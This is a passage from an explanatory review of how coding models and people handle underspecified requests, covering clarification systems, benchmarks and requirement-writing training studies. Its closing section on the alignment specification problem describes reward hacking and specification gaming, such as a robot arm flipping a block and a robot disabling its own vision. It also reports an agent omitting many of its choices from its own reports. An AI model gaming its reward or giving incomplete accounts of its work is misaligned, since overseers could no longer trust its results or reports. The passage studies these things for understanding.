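A model often writes different programs for the same ambiguous request. TiCoder, a research system first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), uses those differences to find out what the person wants. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a later version that works as follows:

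1. The model writes a set of programs from the request, and a set of tests with proposed outputs.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It picks the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no, or that the program doesn't need to handle that input.
5. The system discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test or stops.
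6. It shows the remaining programs, along with the tests the user approved.

To find the most even split, the system divides the smaller group of programs by the larger:

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(\text{passes}, \text{failures})}{\max(\text{passes}, \text{failures})}$$

A test with a score of 1 removes half the programs whichever way the user answers. A test that every program passes scores 0, because the user's answer would not help choose between them.

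Lahiri illustrates this with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. Suppose the model writes ten programs (an invented number), which between them behave in three different ways.

| Programs | Result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | Result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | [2, 3] | [2] |
| 3 | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| 1 (faulty) | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

The model also proposes two tests. In one, the first pair of lists should give [2, 3]. Nine programs pass and one fails, so the score is 1/9. In the other, the second pair should give [2, 2]. Three pass and seven fail, so the score is 3/7, and TiCoder asks about this test first.

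A user who wants each shared number listed once answers no, and TiCoder discards the three programs that returned [2, 2]. The faulty program remains because it didn't return [2, 2]. TiCoder then shows the user the other test, the user answers yes, and TiCoder discards the faulty program. In a second version of TiCoder, the user can type the correct output instead of only rejecting a wrong one. Typing [2] would have removed all four unwanted programs at once.

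The method can only reveal choices on which the programs differ. If all ten programs list the shared numbers in the order of the first list, TiCoder will never ask about the order, even if the user wants the numbers sorted. This gap is serious because Richter and Papadakis found that ten programs written from a flawed description are often all based on the same wrong guess.

### What people did with TiCoder

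Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Six worked in industry and nine in academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Eleven had used Python for more than five years and none for less than a year, so the study did not test novices.

Each participant did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task had five programs, the same for every participant. Four were wrong, and participants had to say which, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five. Another first asked whether the outputs of two tests were right, and a third asked participants to type the outputs for the same two inputs. Both then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

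Participants judged the programs correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% when they approved or rejected outputs, and 64% when they typed the outputs themselves. Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically reliable. Participants also reported less mental effort with either version of TiCoder, and they took no longer than without it.

The task was easier in the experiment than in normal use of TiCoder, because the researchers had chosen tests that each ruled out one or two of the wrong programs. Even so, three or four programs usually remained after the two tests, and participants had to read or run them to pick the right one. Someone who can't read code would need more tests to choose among them.

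One task shows how easily a proposed answer can sway people. The program had to find the smallest number, counting up from 0, that was missing from a sorted list, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to type the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. If the user gives or accepts a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

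To measure the benefit on more problems, the researchers replaced the user with a reference solution that always answered correctly. On one set of short Python problems, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes-or-no answer and to 83.7% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question, which matters for people who sometimes answer wrongly. Someone with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly has a 77% chance of getting all five right ($0.95^5$).

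### Detecting that a question is needed

Tests work best when a short example can show the choice. For other choices, such as whether the treasurer should be able to edit payment records, a question in words may be easier. Either way, the system first has to detect that the request leaves something open.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between generated programs, as TiCoder does, to decide when to ask the user questions. It generates several programs and runs them on many inputs. If the outputs all match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it shows the model examples of the conflicting programs and has it identify what in the request could explain the difference. The model then writes questions for the user, such as whether a list should be in ascending or descending order.

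The system found 140 of 427 short Python problems ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With answers from ten people, GPT-4's pass@1 on the whole set rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. All ten had at least three years of Python experience, and they could see each problem's tests, including the expected outputs, while answering. The result shows that a model can use good answers, but ordinary users don't have tests like these to consult.

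HumanEvalComm, a benchmark by Wu and Fard, changes programming problems so that they need clarification, then checks whether a model asks a question or goes straight to code. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), a model trained to ask questions did so in 63.6% of cases on a later version of the benchmark. Its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double the rate of the comparison models. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a separate classifier to flag unclear requests before the coding model answers.

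HumanEvalComm doesn't record which detail is missing from each problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) did record this in *ClarifyCodeBench*. They deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote the question that would recover each one. Three of the five models they compared by type of detail asked every needed question about numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. None of the five asked more than 12.5% of the needed questions about comparison rules, such as how to break ties. Some types probably had very few examples, so the exact percentages mean little. But a model that asks about rounding may still not ask about ties, which people also tend to overlook.

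Programs written for a clear request can also disagree because of coding errors, and a system that relies on disagreement then asks pointless questions. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the ClarifyGPT method with GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark and found that only 20% of its questions matched a missing detail. This figure may be slightly unfair to the method, since a sensible question counted as needless if the annotators had not listed it.

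Their own method, CONTRA, starts by having the model list possible questions and drop any that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each answer. It keeps the question only if, on the same input, at least two of the three programs for each answer give the same result, and that result differs between the two answers.

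For the secretary's list, one question might be whether two blank email addresses count as a match. The programs keep one Ann Lee if they do and both if they don't, so the question is worth asking. Another might be whether to store the names in a list or a dictionary, which the secretary couldn't have answered. CONTRA would drop that question because the resulting membership list would be the same either way.

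With GPT-5.5, half of CONTRA's questions matched a missing detail, and the questions covered 37% of all the missing details. The final programs improved much less, passing the tests 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% when GPT-5.5 decided whether to ask. One possible reason is that the benchmark's original problems are public, so a model's training data may already include some of the details that the researchers removed.

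### Whether agents ask without being told

Several studies have measured how often models ask questions when a task's instructions are incomplete. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, shortened 500 software fault reports, leaving out important details, and had agents fix the faults. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, observed three models in 300 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. In both studies, a language model played the user.

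| Study | Instruction or option to ask | How often the model asked |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | None | Almost never |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Could ask if anything was unclear | Claude Sonnet 4: 56% of incomplete tasks and 8% of complete ones; Qwen 3 Coder: never |
| Gulati and colleagues | Had a tool for asking the user | GPT-5.2: 52% of sessions; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 23%; Gemini 3 Flash: 0% |
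| Fang and colleagues, *ClarifyCodeBench* | Had to ask if the task was ambiguous | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.29 questions per task, when 1.65 were needed; GPT-5: 0.70 |
| Fang and colleagues, *CONTRA* | Had to ask or write code | GPT-5.5: asked about 15% of the missing details |

Some of the gaps in the office tasks were harmless, so a model could reasonably have asked nothing in those sessions. Not asking is harder to justify in the other rows. When GPT-5.5 asked questions, 59% of them matched a missing detail, so its main failing was that it rarely asked. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help. On *ClarifyCodeBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with extended reasoning than without it.

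The software around the model may also affect how often it asks. In the CONTRA experiments, two coding agents ran the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked about 6% of the missing details, and OpenHands asked about 8%. On tasks with nothing missing, OpenHands asked at least one question 32.5% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Code.

Telling a model to ask questions has different effects on different models. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the incomplete tasks, down from 44%, and it asked fewer needless questions. The same instruction made DeepSeek-V2 ask far less often. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every task, including 93% of the complete ones, and Qwen 3 Coder still never asked.

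In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 projects based on real freelance jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents had instructions to clarify the requirements before coding, so the study can't show whether they would have asked unprompted. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed 67% after asking questions.

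These gains are far larger than those in the CONTRA experiments, probably because nobody can guess a particular client's file formats and business rules from general knowledge. An application for a small club is more like those client projects than like a programming exercise. But the simulated client had the complete requirements, and a second model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. Real people give vaguer answers, so *ClarEval* (2026) uses scripted replies that can be incomplete or add a new ambiguity.

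### When a question is worth the interruption

A question is worth asking when the expected harm of guessing exceeds the trouble of answering. If $p$ is the chance that the model guesses wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of answering, the system should ask when

$$pL > c.$$

If a question takes half a minute to answer and a wrong guess would waste an hour, the question is worth asking when the model has more than a 1 in 120 chance of guessing wrong. A button's colour takes seconds to change later, so the model should choose one without asking.

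This rule treats each question separately, but answering becomes more of a burden as questions accumulate. If four out of five are pointless, a person may stop reading carefully and give a careless answer to the one that matters. People may also not know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about code details that users were unlikely to know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the existing code first, then asked about the behaviour the user wanted. They needed about four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six and gained only slightly more information.

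Clarification also tends to help more when it comes early. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at set points while agents worked on tasks that required various software tools. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, agents solved 40% of the tasks without clarification and 78% when they received it a tenth of the way through. Clarification halfway through raised the figure only to 44%, and later clarification made no difference. Clarification about which data to use could come later than clarification about the goal, but it still brought little benefit after the halfway point.

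In the unscripted office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. That is too late for a question about the goal. A late question does little harm in the secretary's short program, because the agent can rewrite it in minutes. It does more harm in an application that has already sent emails or changed records.

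### Specifications drafted by the model

A model can also write out its understanding of the whole task before it codes. GitHub Spec Kit organises AI coding around written requirements of this kind. Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which they read the existing files, propose a plan and wait for the user's approval before changing anything.

Such a draft helps a novice because it is in ordinary language, and it can mention cases the person never considered, such as blank email addresses. But a long, well-organised document is easy to approve without checking each line, and the model's guesses look much like requirements when it writes both in the same confident style. A plan may also describe mainly which files the agent will change, and the secretary can't learn from that who stays on the membership list.

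The draft is more useful if it lists the model's assumptions separately. Agents don't reliably do this on their own. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that reviews Claude Code's choices once it finishes coding, and tried it on 40 small changes to existing software. Without the tool, 4.3% of the choices Claude Code reported came with an explanation of what the request had left open. With it, 59.7% did. Of the 262 choices the tool listed, 116 were missing from the agent's own report. The tool was made for developers, but a similar list in plain language would show a novice where to look for wrong guesses.

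Some systems correct the description without consulting anyone. Specification alignment means making the model's interpretation of a task match what the task requires. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a game that uses a list of numbers. A player may erase a number if it is not divisible by its position plus one, and the program must determine whether the player can erase the whole list.

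The rules don't specify whether the remaining numbers move up after each deletion. With the list [1, 3], the player can erase the 1 because it isn't divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves to first place, the player can erase it for the same reason, and the answer is yes. If it stays in second place, the player can't erase it because it is divisible by 3, and the answer is no.

BeSpec has the model break the task into numbered rules and predict how a correct program should behave. It then generates several programs, runs them and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the predictions. When it finds a conflict, it checks any examples supplied with the task, then checks whether the programs that pass them agree. If neither resolves the conflict, another model acts as judge. If a missing rule caused the conflict, BeSpec adds it (in this example, that the remaining numbers move up) and generates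 new programs.

Across three models, BeSpec raised pass@1 by 9% to 24% relative to the strongest competing method. After alignment, most of the remaining failures came from programs that didn't follow the specification correctly. The method suits tasks whose intended meaning a careful reader could work out from the wording, the examples or common conventions. Two of the game's examples, [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7], give the answer yes whether or not the numbers move up, so they don't show which rule is intended. A reader can work that out from convention, because items in a list normally move up when one is removed. But no convention determines what a particular club wants to do about blank email addresses, and BeSpec never asks the user.

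### Specifications a computer can check

Another weakness of specifications in ordinary language is that software can't mechanically check a program against them, a criticism Lahiri makes of Spec Kit and similar tools. He argues that models should turn requests into formal statements that a computer can check, because people now accept large amounts of generated code without reading it. The simplest of these are tests. Stronger ones are conditions that every result must meet, and for some of these conditions, a computer can prove that a program meets them for all possible inputs.

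There is some evidence that models can write useful conditions. On a collection of real faults in Java programs, Lahiri reports, model-written conditions caught one in eight. But a condition can itself be wrong, and he uses two properties to judge it. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct program, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. If $A$ is again the set of programs the person would accept, and $S$ is the set that satisfies the specification, then

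$$\text{sound: } A \subseteq S, \qquad \text{complete: } S \subseteq A.$$

Completeness in this sense is the same requirement that makes a prompt sufficient.

Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires that every number in the result appear in both lists and that no number appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong. It is sound for someone who wants each shared number once, but it isn't complete. Given [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but also [2] and an empty list, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version also requires the result to include every number that appears in both lists.

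Software can find such gaps by altering a correct output and checking whether the specification rejects the altered versions. Suppose it changes [2, 3] to [], [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The original specification rejects only the last two, so it scores 50% for completeness on this test. The corrected version rejects all four. The software checks soundness by confirming that the specification accepts the correct output.

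These checks depend on someone knowing that [2, 3] is correct. A person who wants repeated numbers kept would say that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The corrected specification rejects that result, so the same specification is unsound for this person. A model can propose tests, find contradictions and prove that a program meets a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification describes what they want. Lahiri accepts this limit, and writes that there is no oracle for the correctness of a specification other than the user.

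### Which methods suit someone who can't read code

The users of TiCoder and ClarifyGPT in these studies were experienced programmers, so the results don't show how well either method would work for novices. The best indirect evidence comes from Zi and colleagues' students, who predicted a function's results far better from its description than from its code. This suggests that novices would find it easier to judge example results than code. The students were also working from someone else's description, and people should do better with examples from their own tasks.

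| Method | What the person has to do | Main risk for a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Approving example results | Decide whether a result is right | Accepting a plausible wrong result |
| Typing the right result | Work out the answer | Making a mistake in an awkward case |
| Answering questions | Choose what should happen | Not understanding the question |
| Approving a plan | Read the whole document | Missing a wrong assumption |
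| Approving a formal specification | Read logical notation | Being unable to judge it |

Example results are the most promising of these for rules about data, provided the system shows them as ordinary lists or screens instead of Python. Questions are better for choices that a single result can't show, such as who may see members' addresses. Novices shouldn't have to approve a formal specification, but a system could use one internally and show them examples that the specification accepts and rejects.

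A model can also combine questions with tests. A question about blank email addresses is easier to answer if it comes with two short lists, one that keeps both members called Ann Lee and another that keeps only one. Showing both results side by side may also make people less likely to accept whatever the model proposes first.

People can request this in an ordinary chat. The secretary might add the following to the original prompt:

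> Before writing any code, ask me about anything I haven't specified that would change who stays on the list. Ask one question at a time, in plain language, and show me a short example of the result for each possible answer. If a choice would not affect the list, make it yourself. When you finish, list every assumption you made.

None of these studies tested this wording, and a model may still overlook the case that matters. Asking for a list of assumptions gives the secretary a second chance to catch that case.

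A good question can also show that the person doesn't know the answer. The secretary may never have had to decide whether two records with the same name and no email address belong to one member or two. Neither the model nor a formal specification can settle that, so the program should keep both records and flag them until someone contacts the members.

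## Learning to write complete requirements

AI models ask about only some of the details a prompt leaves out, so people still have to think of many of them on their own. Short training can make them better at this. In the strongest experiment so far, 40 minutes of practice nearly doubled people's scores, but only to an average of 41%. It is not yet known whether the benefit lasts.

### Practising requirements instead of prompts

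*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of training with 30 prompting novices who had little or no background in language technology. They came from fields such as psychology, literature and information systems. Some may have known how to program, so the results don't apply only to people without programming training.

Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 15 people to each kind of training. Everyone took a 20-minute test, trained for 40 minutes and took another 20-minute test with different tasks. Each task showed examples of a finished product in use, and participants had to write a prompt that would reproduce the product.

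Three of the six tasks involved making programs: the games Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect4 and Tetris. The other three involved chatbots, which run directly on their prompts and need no generated code. One chatbot gave travel advice, one helped with outlines and one proofread emails. Each test had one game and one chatbot, and all participants trained on Tetris and the email proofreader. The games came from an introductory programming course whose teachers had added unusual requirements to stop students from cheating with language models. In Connect4, for example, the program had to cross out the winning cells.

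During training, the requirements group described each product to a tutoring chatbot instead of writing prompts. The chatbot compared their descriptions with a list of requirements written by experts. Someone who reversed the dimensions of the Tetris board got a hint to check them. When a participant got a requirement right, the experts' version appeared on the screen. The software could also build a game from a wrong or vague description. For instance, "Use keys to move pieces" might produce a game in which the pieces could move upwards.

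The tutorial group watched a 20-minute video about giving clear instructions, assigning the model a role, specifying a format and providing examples. They then wrote prompts for the same two products and tried them in ChatGPT.

Graders gave each test prompt two scores. One was the percentage of the experts' requirements that the prompt described correctly. The other was the percentage of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. The overall score was the average of the two.

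| | Requirements group | Tutorial group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Average gain | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Length of prompts after training | 796 characters | 458 characters |
| Changed a requirement when revising a chatbot prompt | 8 of 15 people | 2 of 15 people |

The requirements group improved mainly by leaving out fewer requirements, 3.2 per person, down from 5.6. Incorrect or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7 per person.

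The 19-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of the training, because half of the score measured the skill the requirements group had practised. The group's score for describing requirements rose by 25.4 points, but its score for features in the finished product rose by only 12.7. These averages also combine games and chatbots, so the gain for programs alone could be larger or smaller.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the training worked. The requirements group had a tutor with access to the right answers, and its feedback was right about 89% of the time in a sample that Ma and colleagues checked. The tutorial group had only ChatGPT's output to learn from. Ma and colleagues suspect that this difference mattered a great deal, because a weak first prompt produces a result too poor for learners to see what is missing.

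### Whether better requirements gave better results

Across all the test tasks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.71, so people who described more of the requirements usually got more of the features. For Tic-Tac-Toe the correlation was 0.90, but for Connect4 it was only 0.10.

The reason seems to be that GPT-4o sometimes built Connect4 as plain text and sometimes with graphics. The text versions always announced whose turn it was, even if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Of the six people who asked for this message and were given a graphical version, only one got it. Requests for visual features, such as highlighting a column, often led the model to choose graphics, so a fuller prompt could result in a version that the model built less well. With o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the correlation for Connect4 rose to 0.67. The training also helped slightly more with that model, where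 the requirements group gained 23 points and the tutorial group gained 2.

Missing requirements were linked to worse results (a correlation of -0.49), while inaccurate ones were not (0.05). Ma and colleagues conclude that models can correct inaccuracies but struggle to fill gaps. The comparison is weak, though, because people averaged less than one inaccurate statement each.

Software that rewrites prompts did not replace the training. Ma and colleagues ran everyone's prompts through a popular tool, Prompt Maker, which raised the tutorial group's gain to 7.3 points. The tool could add a conventional requirement, such as a message for a tied game. But 51 prompts lacked the instruction to cross out the winning cells, and the tool added it to none of them. In two people's prompts, it turned the word "interactive" into a request for a web application, which GPT-4o built badly.

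### A lesson that fits into one class

Tran and colleagues tested a 45-minute lesson on prompting, which is easier to add to an existing course. They randomly assigned sessions of engineering students to this lesson or to one of the same length on code tracing, which means working out step by step what a program does. The prompting lesson covered inputs and outputs, ways of transforming data, conditions, special cases and repairing failed prompts. Students also learned a template with spaces for the input, the output, how to get from one to the other, and an example, but not for special cases, although the lesson covered them.

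Scores on eight Prompt Problems rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and 1.1 after code tracing. After adjusting for students' experience and confidence, the difference between the groups was 0.76 of a problem (95% confidence interval -0.02 to 1.53). The lesson probably helped, but the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect. Only the prompting group practised on Prompt Problems during their lesson, so some of their gain may come from familiarity with the format.

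Students' confidence in their prompting rose by 35 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 22 points after code tracing, even though the code-tracing group's scores hardly changed. Increased confidence is therefore poor evidence that a student's prompting has improved.

The same caution applies to *Prompt Coach* (2026), which reports on a tutoring system for professional developers. The average quality score of their prompts rose from 63.0 to 71.7 after an hour, and all of them thought they had improved. But the model that scored the prompts used the same set-up as the tutor's evaluator, so the rise may partly reflect learning how to score well with that evaluator. Before training, these developers also tended to leave out constraints and edge cases.

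### Prompt Problems as a teaching exercise

Researchers designed Prompt Problems for teaching, though they have also used them to measure how often novices succeed. Prather and colleagues saw the need for them in an exploratory study of graduate students, who sent ChatGPT vague prompts and then asked it to fix the errors instead of looking for the cause. Prather's team built a website called Promptly to give beginners practice.

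Promptly shows a student a problem as a picture or a few examples. In one problem, a function called `speak` turns "STEAK" into "5734K". The site supplies the opening words of the prompt, and the student completes it. A model then writes the function, and the site runs it against a set of tests. If any fail, the student sees only the first failure, so that they can concentrate on one fault. They can change the prompt but not the code.

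One student spent 14 attempts on variations of a request to replace letters with similar-looking numbers. They then noticed that T had to become 7, added this to the prompt, and passed on the 17th attempt. In this case the exercise worked as intended, since the student found the missing detail by comparing the prompt with the result.

Promptly can also accept a poor prompt. Another student passed with little more than a function's name and an example of its use, `scramble("hello", 0)`. They then submitted much the same prompt 13 more times and failed every time. Prather and colleagues suggest generating several programs from each prompt and accepting the prompt only if they all work.

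Many students in this first-year course said the exercise made them think about what a function should do before writing it, or introduced them to new ways of coding. Others disliked code that used functions they hadn't learned, or worried about relying on the model. One student struggled to get code that handled capital letters correctly, ended up listing every letter with its replacement, and complained that this was "effectively like writing the code myself".

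Students who used the chat version in Auckland were mostly positive too. Pădurean and colleagues asked 916 of them whether describing the problems was easier than writing code, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 5. But neither study tested whether the exercises improved students' prompts on new problems.

Practice alone may not be enough, since Ma and colleagues' tutorial group also practised with a model and barely improved. Students using Promptly could see that a prompt had failed but got no advice on writing a better one. Pădurean and colleagues propose templates that gradually offer less support, exercises in which students build a prompt from fragments and reject the irrelevant ones, and software that points out gaps before the model writes any code. They haven't tested these ideas yet.

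### Describing code that already exists

A related exercise starts from code instead of examples. In *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024), Denny, Prather and colleagues showed students a short function with uninformative names and asked them to describe its purpose in plain English. A model wrote a new function from the description, and software checked whether it behaved like the original. David Smith and Craig Zilles had proposed this way of marking descriptions in *Code Generation Based Grading* (2023). It helps teachers, who have long found written explanations slow and subjective to mark.

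One of the functions goes through a list and records the position of each zero, replacing the previous position. A student could describe the code line by line or state its purpose, which is to return the position of the last zero, or -1 if there is none. Denny and colleagues sorted 1,600 descriptions from an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Descriptions that gave the overall purpose nearly always produced a working function. Line-by-line descriptions worked more than half the time, and those that showed a misunderstanding nearly always failed.

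The exercise therefore tests whether students can read and explain code, a skill that should help them check generated programs. It gives them little practice in deciding what a program should do, because every detail, including the -1, is already in the code.

*Integrating Natural Language Prompting Tasks in Introductory Programming Courses* (Kerslake, Prather and colleagues, 2024) compared both exercises with ordinary programming assessments. The study used the same eight code-description tasks as Denny and colleagues, probably in the same course, so the two studies may share students. It grouped 726 students by their response to the statement "I find programming difficult". The table compares the 68 who disagreed with the 139 who strongly agreed.

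| Measure | Disagreed | Strongly agreed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam on the first half of the course | 72.1% | 42.8% | 29.3 |
| Final exam | 87.0% | 73.1% | 13.9 |
| Programming projects | 93.8% | 82.8% | 11.0 |
| Prompt Problems solved on the first attempt | 55.9% | 45.8% | 10.1 |
| Code descriptions that worked on the first attempt | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

Kerslake and colleagues suggest that the prompting exercises may draw on different skills from ordinary programming, and could suit students who struggle with code. The gap between the groups is smaller than in the exams, but for Prompt Problems it is nearly as large as for the programming projects, which students also completed without supervision. Exam marks and first-attempt success rates are also on different scales. The results show that students who find programming hard can do reasonably well at prompting, but programming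 skill may still matter.

### Whether people should learn programming first

Companies that sell vibe-coding tools say people can skip learning to code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues quote one of them, Replit, as saying that users no longer need to "learn programming languages and syntax". Replit's chief executive has claimed that 75% of users never write a line of code.

People with programming experience tend to write better prompts, according to the studies using Codex and results from Tran and colleagues' pre-test. In Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study of web applications, writing skill also predicted results (a correlation of 0.29), but less well than computer science knowledge did. When they analysed the two together, the variation explained only by computer science knowledge was about twice that explained only by writing skill. But these are all correlations, and people who choose to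 study programming may differ in other ways.

Tran and colleagues' experiment was a small direct test of whether learning about code improves prompting. A lesson in reading code raised one group's prompting scores by only about a tenth of a problem. The prompting lesson added almost nine-tenths, more than the advantage linked to one standard deviation of extra programming experience. A single lesson is much less than a whole course, so this doesn't show that learning to program is useless for prompting. It does suggest that someone with only an hour would do better to study prompting.

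Pădurean and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for letting beginners start with prompts. According to cognitive load theory, people can hold only a little new information in mind at once. Someone learning to program must handle the problem, a method for solving it and the grammar of a new language at the same time. With prompting, they don't have to handle the grammar, so they have more attention for the problem. One student said they understood the logic of the tasks but often struggled with "the precise syntax".

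This argument is plausible, but Pădurean and colleagues didn't measure students' mental effort. They also warn that students may hand too much of the work to the model and accept code without understanding it. A task can feel easier because the model has removed either a distraction or the thinking that the student needed to practise.

The evidence gives little reason to insist on a programming course for someone who wants a small program that is easy to check by using it. The useful habits are probably asking what goes into the program, what should come out and what happens in unusual cases. Tran and colleagues taught these habits without any Python. Reading code becomes much more important when a fault could stay hidden or harm other people.

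A better answer would require following people for longer. Both Ma et al. and Tran et al. gave their final tests immediately after the training. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) unusually retested students about six weeks after a lesson, but that lesson taught them to ask AI for help with learning, not to request programs.

There is also little evidence that practice in prompting improves ordinary programming. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) describes an introductory course taught with language models. The students scored 11% above an international average on an exam question about explaining code in plain English, but did not do notably better on other types of question. Practice in prompting may explain the higher score, but so may other differences between this course and the ones in the average.

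### A checklist for a complete request

Suppose a teacher wants quiz averages for a class and starts with this draft:

> Write a program that works out each pupil's average quiz mark, leaving out the lowest.

The draft allows two different averages for Ben and two for Maya. Ben's marks are 6, 6, 9 and 10. His average is 8.3 if the program drops one 6 and 9.5 if it drops both. Maya scored 8, 5 and 9 and missed one quiz. Her average is 8.5 if the program ignores the missed quiz and drops the 5, but 7.3 if it counts the missed quiz as a zero and drops that.

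The checklist below draws on findings from several studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What to state | Evidence for including it | The teacher's decision |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in and what comes out | Tran and colleagues built their template around this, and their lesson probably helped | A spreadsheet of marks goes in, and a new file of averages comes out |
| The whole rule | In Lucchetti and colleagues' study, prompts with every clue succeeded about twice as often as the rest | Drop the lowest mark, average the others and round to one decimal place |
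| Special cases | Yang and colleagues found that models often miss these when the prompt omits them | Drop a repeated lowest mark only once, and ignore blanks |
| What must never happen | Onagh and Nayebi found that the odds of passing a test were 2.6 times as high when people had listed prohibitions | Never change the original file |
| Anything a stranger wouldn't expect | In Ma and colleagues' study, the rewriting tool never added the crossed-out cells | Write "not enough marks" for a pupil with fewer than two marks |
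| An example of an awkward case | Akli and colleagues found that an example could supply a rule missing from the description | Give the right averages for Ben and Maya |

The evidence that prohibitions help is only correlational, but the long template that asked for them had another benefit. Onagh and Nayebi asked participants to predict how many hidden tests their programs would pass. Those without a template overestimated the pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated it by about 22. Writing out the requirements seems to have made people more cautious, even though their programs were better.

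Those participants also left many of their written requirements out of their prompts, so the teacher should compare the final prompt with the list before sending it:

> The attached spreadsheet has one row per pupil, with a name followed by up to ten quiz marks. For each pupil, leave out the lowest mark and average the rest. If the lowest mark appears more than once, leave it out only once. Ignore blanks, which mean the pupil was absent, but count zeros as real marks. If a pupil has fewer than two marks, write "not enough marks" instead of an average. Round averages to one decimal place, with halves rounded up. Save the names and averages in a new file, in the original order, and never change the original file. For example, marks of 6, 6, 9 and 10 should give 8.3, and marks of 8, blank, 5 and 9 should give 8.5.

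A program could get these two examples right and still be wrong for other pupils. The teacher should therefore work out a few more averages by hand, including one for a pupil with a single mark, leave them out of the prompt, and use them to check the program's results.

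## Comparison with the specification problem in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One of its main difficulties is the specification problem, in which designers give a system an objective, such as a score to maximise, that leaves out something they care about. Novices have a similar difficulty when their prompts leave out what the program needs. Much of the early work on the specification problem concerned systems that couldn't read a request, so only some of its results carry over to code models.

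### Objectives that leave something out

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production. The owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that the machines should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener expected poor results whenever people only partly communicated their purpose to a machine. He wrote that if the machine also acted too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in, people had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

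Later research often concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. The reward function is the rule that sets the reward, and reward misspecification means that this rule differs from what people want.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two forms of the specification problem. A negative side effect is damage to something the reward function doesn't cover. If a robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designers can add a penalty for the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its own vision.

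In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this closely related term for behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face while it wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the block over instead, which put the bottom face on top.

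A fuller objective would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Someone asking a friend to stack two blocks wouldn't think to add that the top one should stay the right way up.

A reward function can also fail because of something it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate step. In its main example, the system that earns the highest average reward stays at that step and never reaches the goal.

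### What optimising does to the omitted parts

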